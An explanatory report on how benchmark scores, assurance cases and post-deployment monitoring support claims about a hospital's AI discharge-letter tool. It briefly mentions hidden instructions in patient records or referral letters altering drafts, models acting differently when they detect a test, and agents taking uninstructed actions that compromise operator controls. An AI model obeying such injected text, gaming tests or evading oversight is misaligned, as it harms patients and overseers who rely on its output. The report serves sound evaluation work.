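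DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. If it answered each question once, the standard error of its generalised accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 86% to 94%. Opus 4.6 (91%) and GPT-5.4 mini (87%) both scored within that interval. Because all the models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would measure the differences between them more precisely, but a one-point lead gives a buyer little reason to prefer one model. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

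NIST proposes using the generalised linear mixed model, which is standard in other fields but which few AI evaluators use. It estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, as does the simpler formula behind the institute's eight-month figure for DeepSeek. On data from 22 models and three benchmarks, the method gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions, but evaluators can check some of them against the data.

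The method can also show what kind of failures lie behind a score. A group of models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, word problems about small tables and judgements about whether an argument is logically valid. On the tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and their results varied more from question to question. On the arguments, they were more likely to get the same question right on one try and wrong on the next. If a hospital's tool failed as the models did on tables, staff could look for the kinds of case it gets wrong and write those letters themselves. If it failed as they did on arguments, running it twice and comparing the drafts might catch more mistakes.

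NIST also found that GPQA-Diamond's human-written difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. So a hospital should not assume that cases its doctors consider easy are easy for the software.

### What a clean record proves

Regulators often care most about rare, serious failures, and a test may not find any. If the tool drafts a letter for each of 300 patients without leaving out a medicine, its failure rate could still be above zero, and a standard calculation gives an upper limit on that rate.

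If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean letters in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. That gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 clean letters the bound is about 1%, so a hospital that sends 20,000 letters a year could not rule out that 200 of them have a medicine missing.

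The rule assumes independent trials. Suppose the evaluators had only 100 patients and asked for each letter in three different wordings. A tool that handles a patient's record once will probably handle it again, so the 300 letters would provide less evidence than letters for 300 different patients. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per case and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same case. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 2, so the 300 letters provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones, and the bound doubles to 2%.

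| Test without a single failure | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 patients, one letter each | 300 | 1% |
| 100 patients, three letters each, correlation 0.5 | 150 | 2% |
| 100 patients, three letters each, correlation 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 30,000 patients, one letter each | 30,000 | 0.01% |

The correction is approximate. A test without failures contains no information about how failures cluster, so the evaluators must take ρ from earlier tests or assume a value. The cautious choice is ρ = 1, which amounts to counting patients instead of letters.

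To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 independent letters without a failure. One failure would raise the number to about 47,000. At five minutes a letter, physicians would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000 letters. Software can check them faster, but then someone has to show that it rarely misses a mistake.

Testing alone is seldom enough for very rare failures, so part of the confidence has to come from how the hospital builds the system. For instance, a simple program could compare each letter with the pharmacy's list and hold back any that don't match.

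### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include published benchmark questions and their answers. Evaluators call this contamination. A model that can solve 70% of new questions of some kind would score 76% on a test of 300 such questions if it had memorized the answers to 60 of them during training, because it would get those 60 right plus 168 of the other 240. Someone who saw only the score could not tell that contamination had added six points.

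The obvious remedy is to keep the questions private. In July 2026, NIST's Information Technology Laboratory launched a programme to do this, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), with testing due to start in August (NIST, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*). The Laboratory keeps the test data closed to developers and the public. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. An organisation can supply a task and an unpublished dataset for NIST to use in measuring leading models, or a developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data. NIST publishes the scores with the models' names and the uncertainty in the scores.

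A hospital could in principle have several models tested on its own kind of record without building a test laboratory. The programme is small for now and started with results from one model and three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists the tests as reading images from quantum-dot devices (641 trials), checking variants in the human genome (10,000) and spotting public safety events in pictures (3,000). The genome test is the closest to medicine. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, and its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. NIST also promises to protect submissions as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive but not secret material. However, the road map lists adequate security for operational data of that kind as an aim for the finished programme, so a hospital would want to check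 that the security is adequate before sending patient records.

Some data cannot leave the organisation that holds it. In March 2026 the institute signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for analysing several organisations' data without pooling it. The aim, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), is to find ways to run evaluations when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. With such software, an evaluator can send a test program to a hospital, which runs it on its own machines and returns only the scores. This is harder when the developer won't share the model either. The agreement covers research and does not yet offer hospitals a service.

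Both projects matter for hospitals and banks because the most realistic test material is in their own files. Privacy law restricts what they can do with patient notes and account histories. Removing names may not be enough, since a rare diagnosis, an age and a small town can together identify someone. Publishing the records would also make them useless as a test once models had been trained on them. Banks also have reason to keep fraud cases secret, because publishing them would teach fraudsters what the bank looks for. Without a protected way to use such files, evaluators fall back on exam questions, which anyone can share.

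A drawback of private tests is that outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. Researchers at Princeton University found errors in the answer key of a public customer-service benchmark. These had made agents look overconfident when they were right. If the benchmark had been private, only the organisation that held the data could have found the errors.

### Testing people with and without AI

A benchmark measures the model alone, while a human-uplift study measures whether people do a task better with AI than without it, for example using an ordinary internet search instead. The institute issued draft guidance on such studies, NIST SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until February 22.

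Security researchers use these studies to test whether a model would help an amateur do dangerous laboratory work. The same design works for ordinary jobs, and the institute's announcement about OpenMined mentions measuring productivity gains. In the hospital, the evaluators would randomly assign doctors to write letters with or without the tool, and count the medicines missing from the signed letters. The count would reflect both doctors who correct the drafts and doctors who trust them too much. The design therefore suits the cases with a person in the loop for which NIST considers benchmarks weak.

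These studies are expensive because they need large samples. Suppose doctors working alone leave out a medicine in 3% of letters and the tool cuts this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluators would need about 3,800 letters in each group if all the letters were independent. But letters by the same doctor are correlated, because a doctor who is careful with one letter tends to be careful with the others. If each doctor writes 21 letters and the correlation is only 0.05, the design effect is again 2, and each group needs about 7,600 letters from about 360 doctors. The developer might well have replaced the model by the time the study ended. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological problems of uplift studies and possible solutions.

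### What the international network has agreed

NAAIMES began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in San Diego in December 2025, and in February 2026 they published eight points of agreement and five open questions. The British institute, AISI, lists them in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

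Four of the points match the advice in AI 800-2: set a clear objective, make the work repeatable, check its quality and state how far the results apply. The members also agreed that evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, report each evaluation separately, and write the main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. Finally, evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well in all of them. A hospital whose patients speak six languages therefore has good reason to ask for evaluations that cover those languages.

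The members did not settle the harder questions: whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models.

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises papers that network members had published on three of these by the time the network met in Seoul in July 2026. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as dangerous datasets and ways around safeguards. The French institute advised evaluators to start by asking who will make the decision and which results would change it. An evaluator who asked a bank examiner those questions before choosing a benchmark would probably choose a different one.

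Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems, which matters most to sector regulators. It covered identifying the relevant risks, building realistic test environments, assembling representative data, and combining scoring by rules, models and people. The network's members agree that evaluators should test systems, but they have not settled on the best way to do it. NIST is also working on the problem. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which starts from the fact that requirements and test methods vary widely across uses of AI.

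## From a model's score to a claim about a deployed system

A hospital that buys the letter-drafting tool wants its patients to go home with complete letters. To infer from a benchmark score that they will, the hospital has to make assumptions about the product built on the model, its own records, the doctors who check the drafts and the people who monitor the results. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and testing the model can supply only part of that evidence.

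### Model, product, workflow and organisation

Federal testers usually examine the model. Evidence about a model consists of benchmark scores and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. One medical benchmark, NOHARM, has 100 basic cases in which a general physician asks a specialist for advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions in these cases, then scored 20 language models and four clinical search tools against the ratings. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention an essential test.

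The product is the model plus the instructions, data connections, search functions and screens that a supplier builds around it. Small additions can greatly change how the model behaves. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) sent three commercial models the opening messages of four imaginary patients. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered a single question. When the researchers added a short set of instructions, this happened in none of the 12. Four patients are too few to show how common the problem is, but the models were the same in both rounds, so the change came from the instructions.

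Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for complete advice improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical search tools worse. The bare model's score can therefore overstate or understate the product's performance, so someone has to test the product itself, preferably on the buyer's own records. A Dutch academic hospital did so in April 2025. Eight clinicians judged 292 pairs of discharge summaries without knowing which summary in each pair was written by a physician and which by a tool inside the hospital's record system. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the tool's were trusted by both of their reviewers. The tool's summaries were more concise but less complete.

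The workflow consists of the product, the people who use it and the procedure they follow. Evidence at this level comes from comparing the same job with and without AI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) made this comparison for real visits to Penda Health clinics in Kenya. Clinicians failed to record key details of the patient's history in 69.1% of visits without AI and 58.9% with it. They ordered unjustified tests in 13.9% of visits without AI and 15.8% with it, though that difference could be due to chance. These figures depend on what clinicians did with the model's advice, so nobody could have worked them out by testing the model alone.

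The deploying organisation trains the staff, decides how many patients each doctor has, pays for monitoring and can switch the tool off. The useful evidence here is more like what an auditor collects than what a test designer does: training records, incident reports, logs, and the name of the person who acts on them. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes how clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London assess AI-generated patient summaries in the hospital's working systems, with a second model also acting as judge. Industrial operators need similar arrangements. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note for a planned profile, gives the example of a plant-monitoring system whose operators watch for conditions "outside verified regions of validity", which means someone at the plant has to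 know where those regions end.

Developers and buyers are good at supplying different kinds of evidence. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, said at an event in May 2026 that developers may not know every end use of their systems but probably know more about measurement than many of the organisations that deploy them. Stevie Bergman of the federal institute said at the same event that adopters need to be able to work out which system is best for their own uses (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). Developers could sensibly supply most of the evidence on the model and the product, and hospitals most of the evidence on the workflow and the organisation, with NIST helping hospitals to collect it.

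### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case uses evidence and an argument to support a claim about what the system will do and where. The evidence can be test results, field records or expert judgements. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for someone to check.

The method comes from safety engineering, where an assurance case about safety is called a safety case. British regulators of nuclear and chemical plants used early versions of it, and it spread after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator give the regulator a written safety case for its installation, and Britain made this a legal duty in 1992. The operator has to explain why its own platform, with its own crew and equipment, is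 safe enough; following a list of rules is not enough. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) lists aerospace, railways, cars and healthcare among the fields that now use assurance cases.

AI developers have taken up the idea more recently, mostly for dangerous capabilities. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three arguments a developer can make: that the model cannot cause a certain harm, that controls stop it from doing so, or that people can trust it not to. The paper's main example is an inability argument for the claim that deploying a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". This claim rests on two smaller ones, that the model would not make attackers more effective at conventional attacks and that it brings no risk of new kinds of attack.

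The federal institute's tests are well suited to showing that a model can't do something, which can support a security claim about many products at once. If skilled testers can't get a model to write a working attack even with its safeguards off, products built on it probably can't write one either, unless a developer adds tools that supply the missing skill. The same kind of test can't support a reliability claim about any of those products, because success doesn't carry over from model to product in this way. A model that summarises records perfectly in a test can still produce bad letters in a hospital if the record system sends it only half the file.

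A claim about a deployed system also has to be much more specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, recommends that such a claim name the versions of the system and model, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system, and how much risk is acceptable. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) gives an example from critical infrastructure, a digital twin (a computer replica) of the airspace that aircraft cross between British airports. Its framework includes places to state the context of use and the assumptions, so that outsiders can question them.

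*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts the evidence in published AI safety cases into several types, including tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, records from real operation, and explanations of how a model works inside. A benchmark counts as a test or a comparison. The hospital will also need user studies and records from operation.

### A case for the discharge-letter tool

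Suppose a group of hospitals uses the tool to draft 50,000 discharge letters a year, and it omits a key fact, such as a new allergy or a changed dose, from 2% of them, or 1,000 drafts. If doctors catch 80% of the omissions before they sign, 200 letters (0.4%) go out with a fact missing. If the doctors read less carefully after some months of routine use and catch only 50%, that number rises to 500 (1%).

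In symbols, the remaining failure rate is m(1 − c), where m is the rate of omissions in drafts and c is the share that doctors catch. The model and its benchmark score are the same in both situations, but the number of faulty letters has more than doubled. To get back to 200 faulty letters while doctors catch only half of the omissions, the supplier would have to cut the tool's omission rate from 2% to 0.8%.

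The hospital group might make this claim: "When doctors on our adult wards use version 3 of the tool and follow our review procedure, no more than 0.5% of the letters they sign in a year will lack a key fact." The argument allows 0.4% for omissions that doctors miss and another 0.1%, or 50 letters, for facts that doctors delete while shortening the draft. The case needs the following premises.

| Premise | Evidence | Could a federal model evaluation support it? |
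|---|---|---|
| 1. The underlying model can pick out key facts from long medical records | A benchmark that uses unpublished records | Yes |
| 2. Text hidden in a record cannot make the tool drop or change a fact | Simulated attacks on the model and on the product | Partly: it can find weaknesses in the model but cannot test the product's defences |
| 3. The tool leaves a key fact out of no more than 2% of drafts on these wards | Physicians compare a sample of drafts with everything known about the patient | No, only a local study can |
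| 4. Doctors catch at least 80% of omissions, in the twelfth month as well as the first | Drafts with planted omissions; repeated checks of signed letters | No, only a local study can |
| 5. Doctors delete a key fact from no more than 0.1% of letters | A comparison of drafts with signed letters | No, only a local study can |
| 6. The group will notice if these rates get worse and can withdraw the tool | Monitoring records, a named person in charge, a practice run | No, only local records can |

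Once the group has good evidence for premise 3, it hardly needs premise 1, because the local study already reflects the model's abilities and limits. A federal result is more useful earlier. If ten suppliers offer such tools, the group can't run ten local studies, but a public score on long medical records would help it choose two or three to try. The institute can also help with method, for example through its draft guidance on studies of people with and without AI, which applies directly to premise 4.

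Premise 3 is harder to test than it looks, partly because the record is incomplete. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied notes from 30,000 American patient visits. An AI product had drafted the notes and clinicians had edited them. The researchers estimate that in more than 45% of the notes, the clinician made at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. Many of these changes may come from something the clinician saw or heard and the software did not. The researchers had ties to a company that sells this kind of software. The figure may also differ for discharge letters, since the study covered only visit notes. If the hospital checks letters only against the written record, it will count a letter as complete even when the most important fact was never recorded.

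The number of errors found also depends on the reviewer. *One note in three* (2026) cites a supplier's evaluation of its own product on 385 consultations, in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. A hospital's choice of reviewer could therefore decide whether a tool passes or fails on premise 3, so the hospital should choose its reviewers before it sees any results.

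### The model alone and the model with a user

Premise 4 is about people, and in experiments, people using a model have often done worse than the model's own score would suggest. The best-known experiment, by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), recruited 1,298 members of the public and used ten medical scenarios. Some participants consulted one of three language models, while a control group did not. Working alone, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, as Hua and colleagues report. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (Du, Paluch and colleagues, 2024, since updated) adds that these participants were no better than the control group at deciding what to do next, and worse at naming the relevant conditions. They often gave the model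 incomplete facts or failed to make good use of its suggestions.

The Oxford models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but the July 2026 test by Hua and colleagues suggests that part of the problem remains. One imaginary patient at first wrote only about vomiting and possible food poisoning, but also had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can make vomiting an emergency. Without the extra instructions, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply. The models responded well to danger once the patient mentioned it, and corrected the patient's unsafe plan in 8 of 9 conversations. But because the messages were scripted, the test can't show how many real patients would have kept writing long enough to mention the insulin.

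Even doctors, who know which facts matter, scored well below the model alone when using GPT-4 in a 2024 trial. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that researchers gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

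By 2026 the help from AI was easier to detect. In April, Wu and colleagues gave 101 American physicians six NOHARM cases each and had them write plans for two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems did alone. Those who used the GPT-5.4 assistant exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and left many of its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had included all of them, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the assistant's own answers in those conversations.

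The scoring may exaggerate the gap. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the plan implied it without stating it, and a busy doctor writes shorter plans than a chatbot does. But other trials have found a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but the teams were not automatically better than the AI alone.

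*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines how physicians decide when to follow AI in a study of skin disease. In the study, 46 physicians answered each question alone, saw an AI tool's answer and its sources, and then kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published figures imply that the tool alone got about 87.5% right on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the sources.

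When the physician was right at first and the tool was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources on the screen seemed to support the tool's answer. If a source did seem to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, but they matter for the hospital's choice of product. Linking each sentence of a draft to the patient's record should make checking faster, but it may also make a wrong sentence more convincing.

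Doctors and students sometimes do better with a model's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial in which students with a model were more accurate than students alone and than the model alone. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports another randomised trial, in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Specialists who did not know which assessments had used AI found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of those made with AI and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% with AI and 37.4% without. Several of the researchers work for Google, which developed the system, but the blind judging is a good safeguard against favouritism.

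A hospital cannot take a model's score and subtract a standard amount for human use, because the effect of human use varies widely. The loss was about 60 percentage points for the public in Oxford, but there was a gain for the rheumatology students. The effect depends on the task, the screen, and the user's knowledge and available time, so premise 4 needs a local study.

### How many omissions doctors catch

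The 80% in the example is invented, and some published catch rates are higher and some lower. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with an error adequately, which implies a catch rate of 25–35%. The physicians sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts without edits, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. If the hospital's doctors caught 30% of omissions, 700 faulty letters would go out each year.

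Reviewers can do far better on other kinds of mistake. *For the record*, a review of software that writes notes from speech, cites a finding that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, removing almost nine in ten. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. A hospital should therefore not use a catch rate from a study of wrong words or invented facts to estimate how many omissions its reviewers will catch.

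An experiment in Seoul comes closest to the hospital's situation. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases, first on their own and then by editing AI drafts. The median writing time fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. Three other physicians rated the edited notes as more complete than those written without AI, at 4.23 against 4.03 on a five-point scale. A hospital should weigh this overall improvement against any omissions that remain.

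The unedited drafts scored even higher for completeness, at 4.34. The physicians made the notes more concise but apparently lost some content, which is the reason for premise 5. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), a study of a Google system, reports a somewhat similar result. The supervising physicians consistently corrected invented facts, but their edits produced no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care measures.

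The Seoul researchers also searched the 50 drafts for errors. One draft described procedures that nobody had performed, and five of the six physicians removed them. Six drafts left something out, but so did 21 of the 36 handwritten notes for the same cases, which omitted the same items. The researchers concluded that these items were probably not very important. Even so, the formula m(1 − c) works only if c is measured on the kinds of omissions the tool really makes. If the tool tends to miss facts that doctors also overlook, a catch rate from a test with planted, obvious omissions will be too high.

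There is less evidence on how the catch rate changes with routine use. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. A doctor who finds an omission in one draft in 50 has even less reason to stay alert than these radiologists did, so the drop from 80% to 50% in the example is quite plausible, but a study that lasts one afternoon could not detect it.

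### Weak premises and how to expose them

People who have to write down why their system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made this objection to safety cases for years, and would rather have engineers try to show that a system is dangerous. The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, supports her objection. The official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft type with decades of service must already be safe.

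An assurance case can also make weak premises look strong. In the table above, premise 4 takes up as much space as premise 3, whether it rests on a careful study or only on a manager's impression that "our doctors always read the draft". A reader who sees a document attached to each of the six premises may not check whether the documents are any good.

One response is to include challengers from outside the developer whose explicit task is to find flaws in the case, as Barrett and colleagues recommend. For the hospital, these might be a pharmacist, a statistician and a family doctor who receives the letters. NOHARM provides some indirect evidence for using outsiders. When one model reviewed another's medical advice, the result was on average 2.6 percentage points better than when a model reviewed its own, though the quality of the final reviewer mattered more. People reviewing an assurance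 case may behave differently from models reviewing medical advice.

Another is to write the doubts into the case. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater, meaning a statement that would break the argument if it were true. The hospital's list could include these:

- The doctors in the study knew that someone would check their letters.
- The planted omissions were easier to spot than real ones.
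- The study took place in June, and new doctors start in July.

Those who wrote the case then have to answer each doubt with evidence, change the system or accept the risk openly. This makes a weak premise harder to overlook, as long as someone has thought of the doubt. Nobody involved with the Nimrod had taken the doubt that mattered seriously enough.

The third reply is to put numbers on confidence, separate from the failure rate in the claim. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose record shows that such predictions are right 95% of the time. In the hospital's case, the 0.5% failure rate is part of the forecast, and the group also has to say how much it trusts it.

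Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a case about cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. If the hospital is 90% sure of each of premises 2 to 6, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure that its argument holds (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Few readers of a table with five well-documented premises would guess that the figure was so low. The claim could still be true even if the argument fails, for example if the tool omits more than expected but doctors also catch more.

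The numbers are judgements, and Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible ones. They tried having language models play a panel of experts, which makes the estimates easier to repeat but not necessarily accurate. They think quantifying a case is worthwhile mainly because it leads people to improve the case. Their evidence is a worked example, so it does not show that systems with a quantified case cause less harm. For the hospital, the multiplication is probably more useful as a guide to where to spend money. If it is 98% sure of premise 3 and 70% sure of premise 4, the money would be better spent on observing how its doctors work than on another benchmark.

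The hospital can also rely less on a chain of premises by adding a second line of evidence. During a trial period, reviewers could count the missing facts in a random sample of signed letters. This would test the 0.5% directly, without multiplying an omission rate by a catch rate, though the sample would have to be large enough to measure so small a rate. The two lines of evidence support each other only if they don't share a weakness. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without checking for common causes of failure. If the same three physicians judge the drafts and the signed letters, and none of them knows that a certain drug requires a blood test after discharge, they will miss the omission both times.

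## Keeping assurance valid after deployment

The hospital group's claim covered version 3 of the letter-drafting tool, used on adult wards by doctors who follow a set review procedure. Suppose the group had good evidence for every premise on the day it deployed the tool. A year later it still has the same evidence, but the tool, the patients, the doctors and the attackers may all have changed.

### How an evaluation ages

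A supplier can replace the language model inside a product without changing what users see on screen. The evidence for Premise 3, that the tool leaves a key fact out of no more than 2% of drafts, then comes from tests of a model that is no longer in use. If the new model omits a key fact from 3% of drafts and doctors still catch 80% of the omissions, they will miss 300 faulty letters a year. Including the 50 letters from which doctors delete a key fact themselves, the rate is 0.7%, above the 0.5% in the claim. The catch rate may also change, because a new model can leave out different facts.

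*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that buyers find it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features before they go live. The FDA can approve some planned updates in advance, but only for software that counts as a medical device. A hospital that runs its own copy of an open-weight model can decide when to change it, but must also maintain the software.

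The patients can change while the software stays the same, which is one form of data drift. Suppose the tool omits a key fact from 1% of letters for patients with short records and 11% of letters for patients with long ones. If a tenth of patients have long records, the average is 2%. If a geriatric hospital joins the group and raises that share to three tenths, the average doubles to 4%. Premise 3 is then false, but rerunning the benchmark on the model would show nothing wrong.

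Users adapt as well. Premise 4, that doctors catch at least 80% of omissions, already allowed for the risk that they read less carefully after some months. But doctors may also write less detailed notes because they expect the tool to fill in the rest, which gives it less information and undermines premise 3. A children's ward may also start using the tool, which would be outside the context of use that the evidence covers.

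New attacks threaten premise 2, that text hidden in a record cannot make the tool drop or change a fact. The testers could only simulate attacks they knew about or could invent. If someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in a scanned referral letter, the old test results immediately lose much of their value, even though nothing in the hospital has changed.

Some evidence is misleading from the start, because a model may act differently when it detects a test. Slides from Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, make the broader claim that AI behaviour is shaped in operation and not fully determined before deployment. That is probably truer of an agent connected to live systems than of a tool that only drafts letters, but in both cases the hospital has to notice when things get worse and be able to withdraw the tool (premise 6).

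### What NIST learned about monitoring

Rao and colleagues wrote NIST AI 800-4, which the federal institute published in March 2026. They reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The federal agencies they list include the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent, but no banking supervisor or energy regulator. They set out to record the problems people have with monitoring, so the document doesn't provide a ready-made method for a hospital to use.

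They sort monitoring into six categories. The last column applies each to the letter-drafting tool.

| Category | What to measure | What the hospital might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of drafts with a key fact missing |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Whether the tool receives the whole patient record every time |
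| Human factors | How people and the system interact | The share of omissions that doctors catch |
| Security | Where attackers could exploit or misuse the system | Hidden instructions in incoming documents |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules | Who can read the stored drafts |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Whether some groups of patients get worse letters |

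Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, and security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean researchers have neglected human factors. If so, hospitals have the least help with premise 4, which was already among the hardest to support.

Many of the barriers arise from not knowing the right answer. To count omissions, someone has to read the record and decide what the letter should have contained, and in live use such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. The hospital also needs a baseline and a threshold for action. Without the 2% from its first study, it could not tell whether 3% was a deterioration. Automated surveys are a poor substitute for reviewing records. One workshop participant expected people to ignore them or to answer only when unhappy.

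Information is split between companies. A hospital cannot see what the developer changed, and the developer depends on hospitals to report back. Logs may contain personal data that the hospital cannot lawfully share without consent. Participants said that trade secrets and the lack of any reward for reporting incidents also give companies reasons to keep quiet. Some said no one will build monitoring until customers want it.

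Even a well-funded programme can measure the wrong thing. Participants raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its meaning once people have to meet it as a target. If the hospital judged its doctors by how often they edit drafts, they would probably make more trivial changes, such as moving commas, but restore missing allergies no more often.

Rao and colleagues also list open questions about who should monitor what, when, why and how. They found no agreement on who has to fix a problem once someone detects it, or on which measures from pre-release testing still work in daily use. One participant said that outside evaluations are often one-off events.

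When to monitor is partly a question of arithmetic. The hospital group sends about 960 letters a week. If its reviewers checked a random 100 drafts each week, they would almost certainly detect a jump in the omission rate from 2% to 10% in the first week. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, they would need to check about 1,400 drafts, which would take 14 weeks. In that time the group would send about 13,500 letters, about 27 more of them faulty than the claim allows. Whether that is acceptable is a medical judgement, which the hospital group can make before deciding how many reviewers to pay. Guidance for banks already treats monitoring as part of model risk management.

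### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Monitoring is of little use without a definition of an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which CISA issued with NIST and the NSA on October 16, 2026, offers definitions, though mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. It contains ten voluntary practices: two each on preparation, detection and response, one on recovery and three on reporting.

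The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to set the limits of the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

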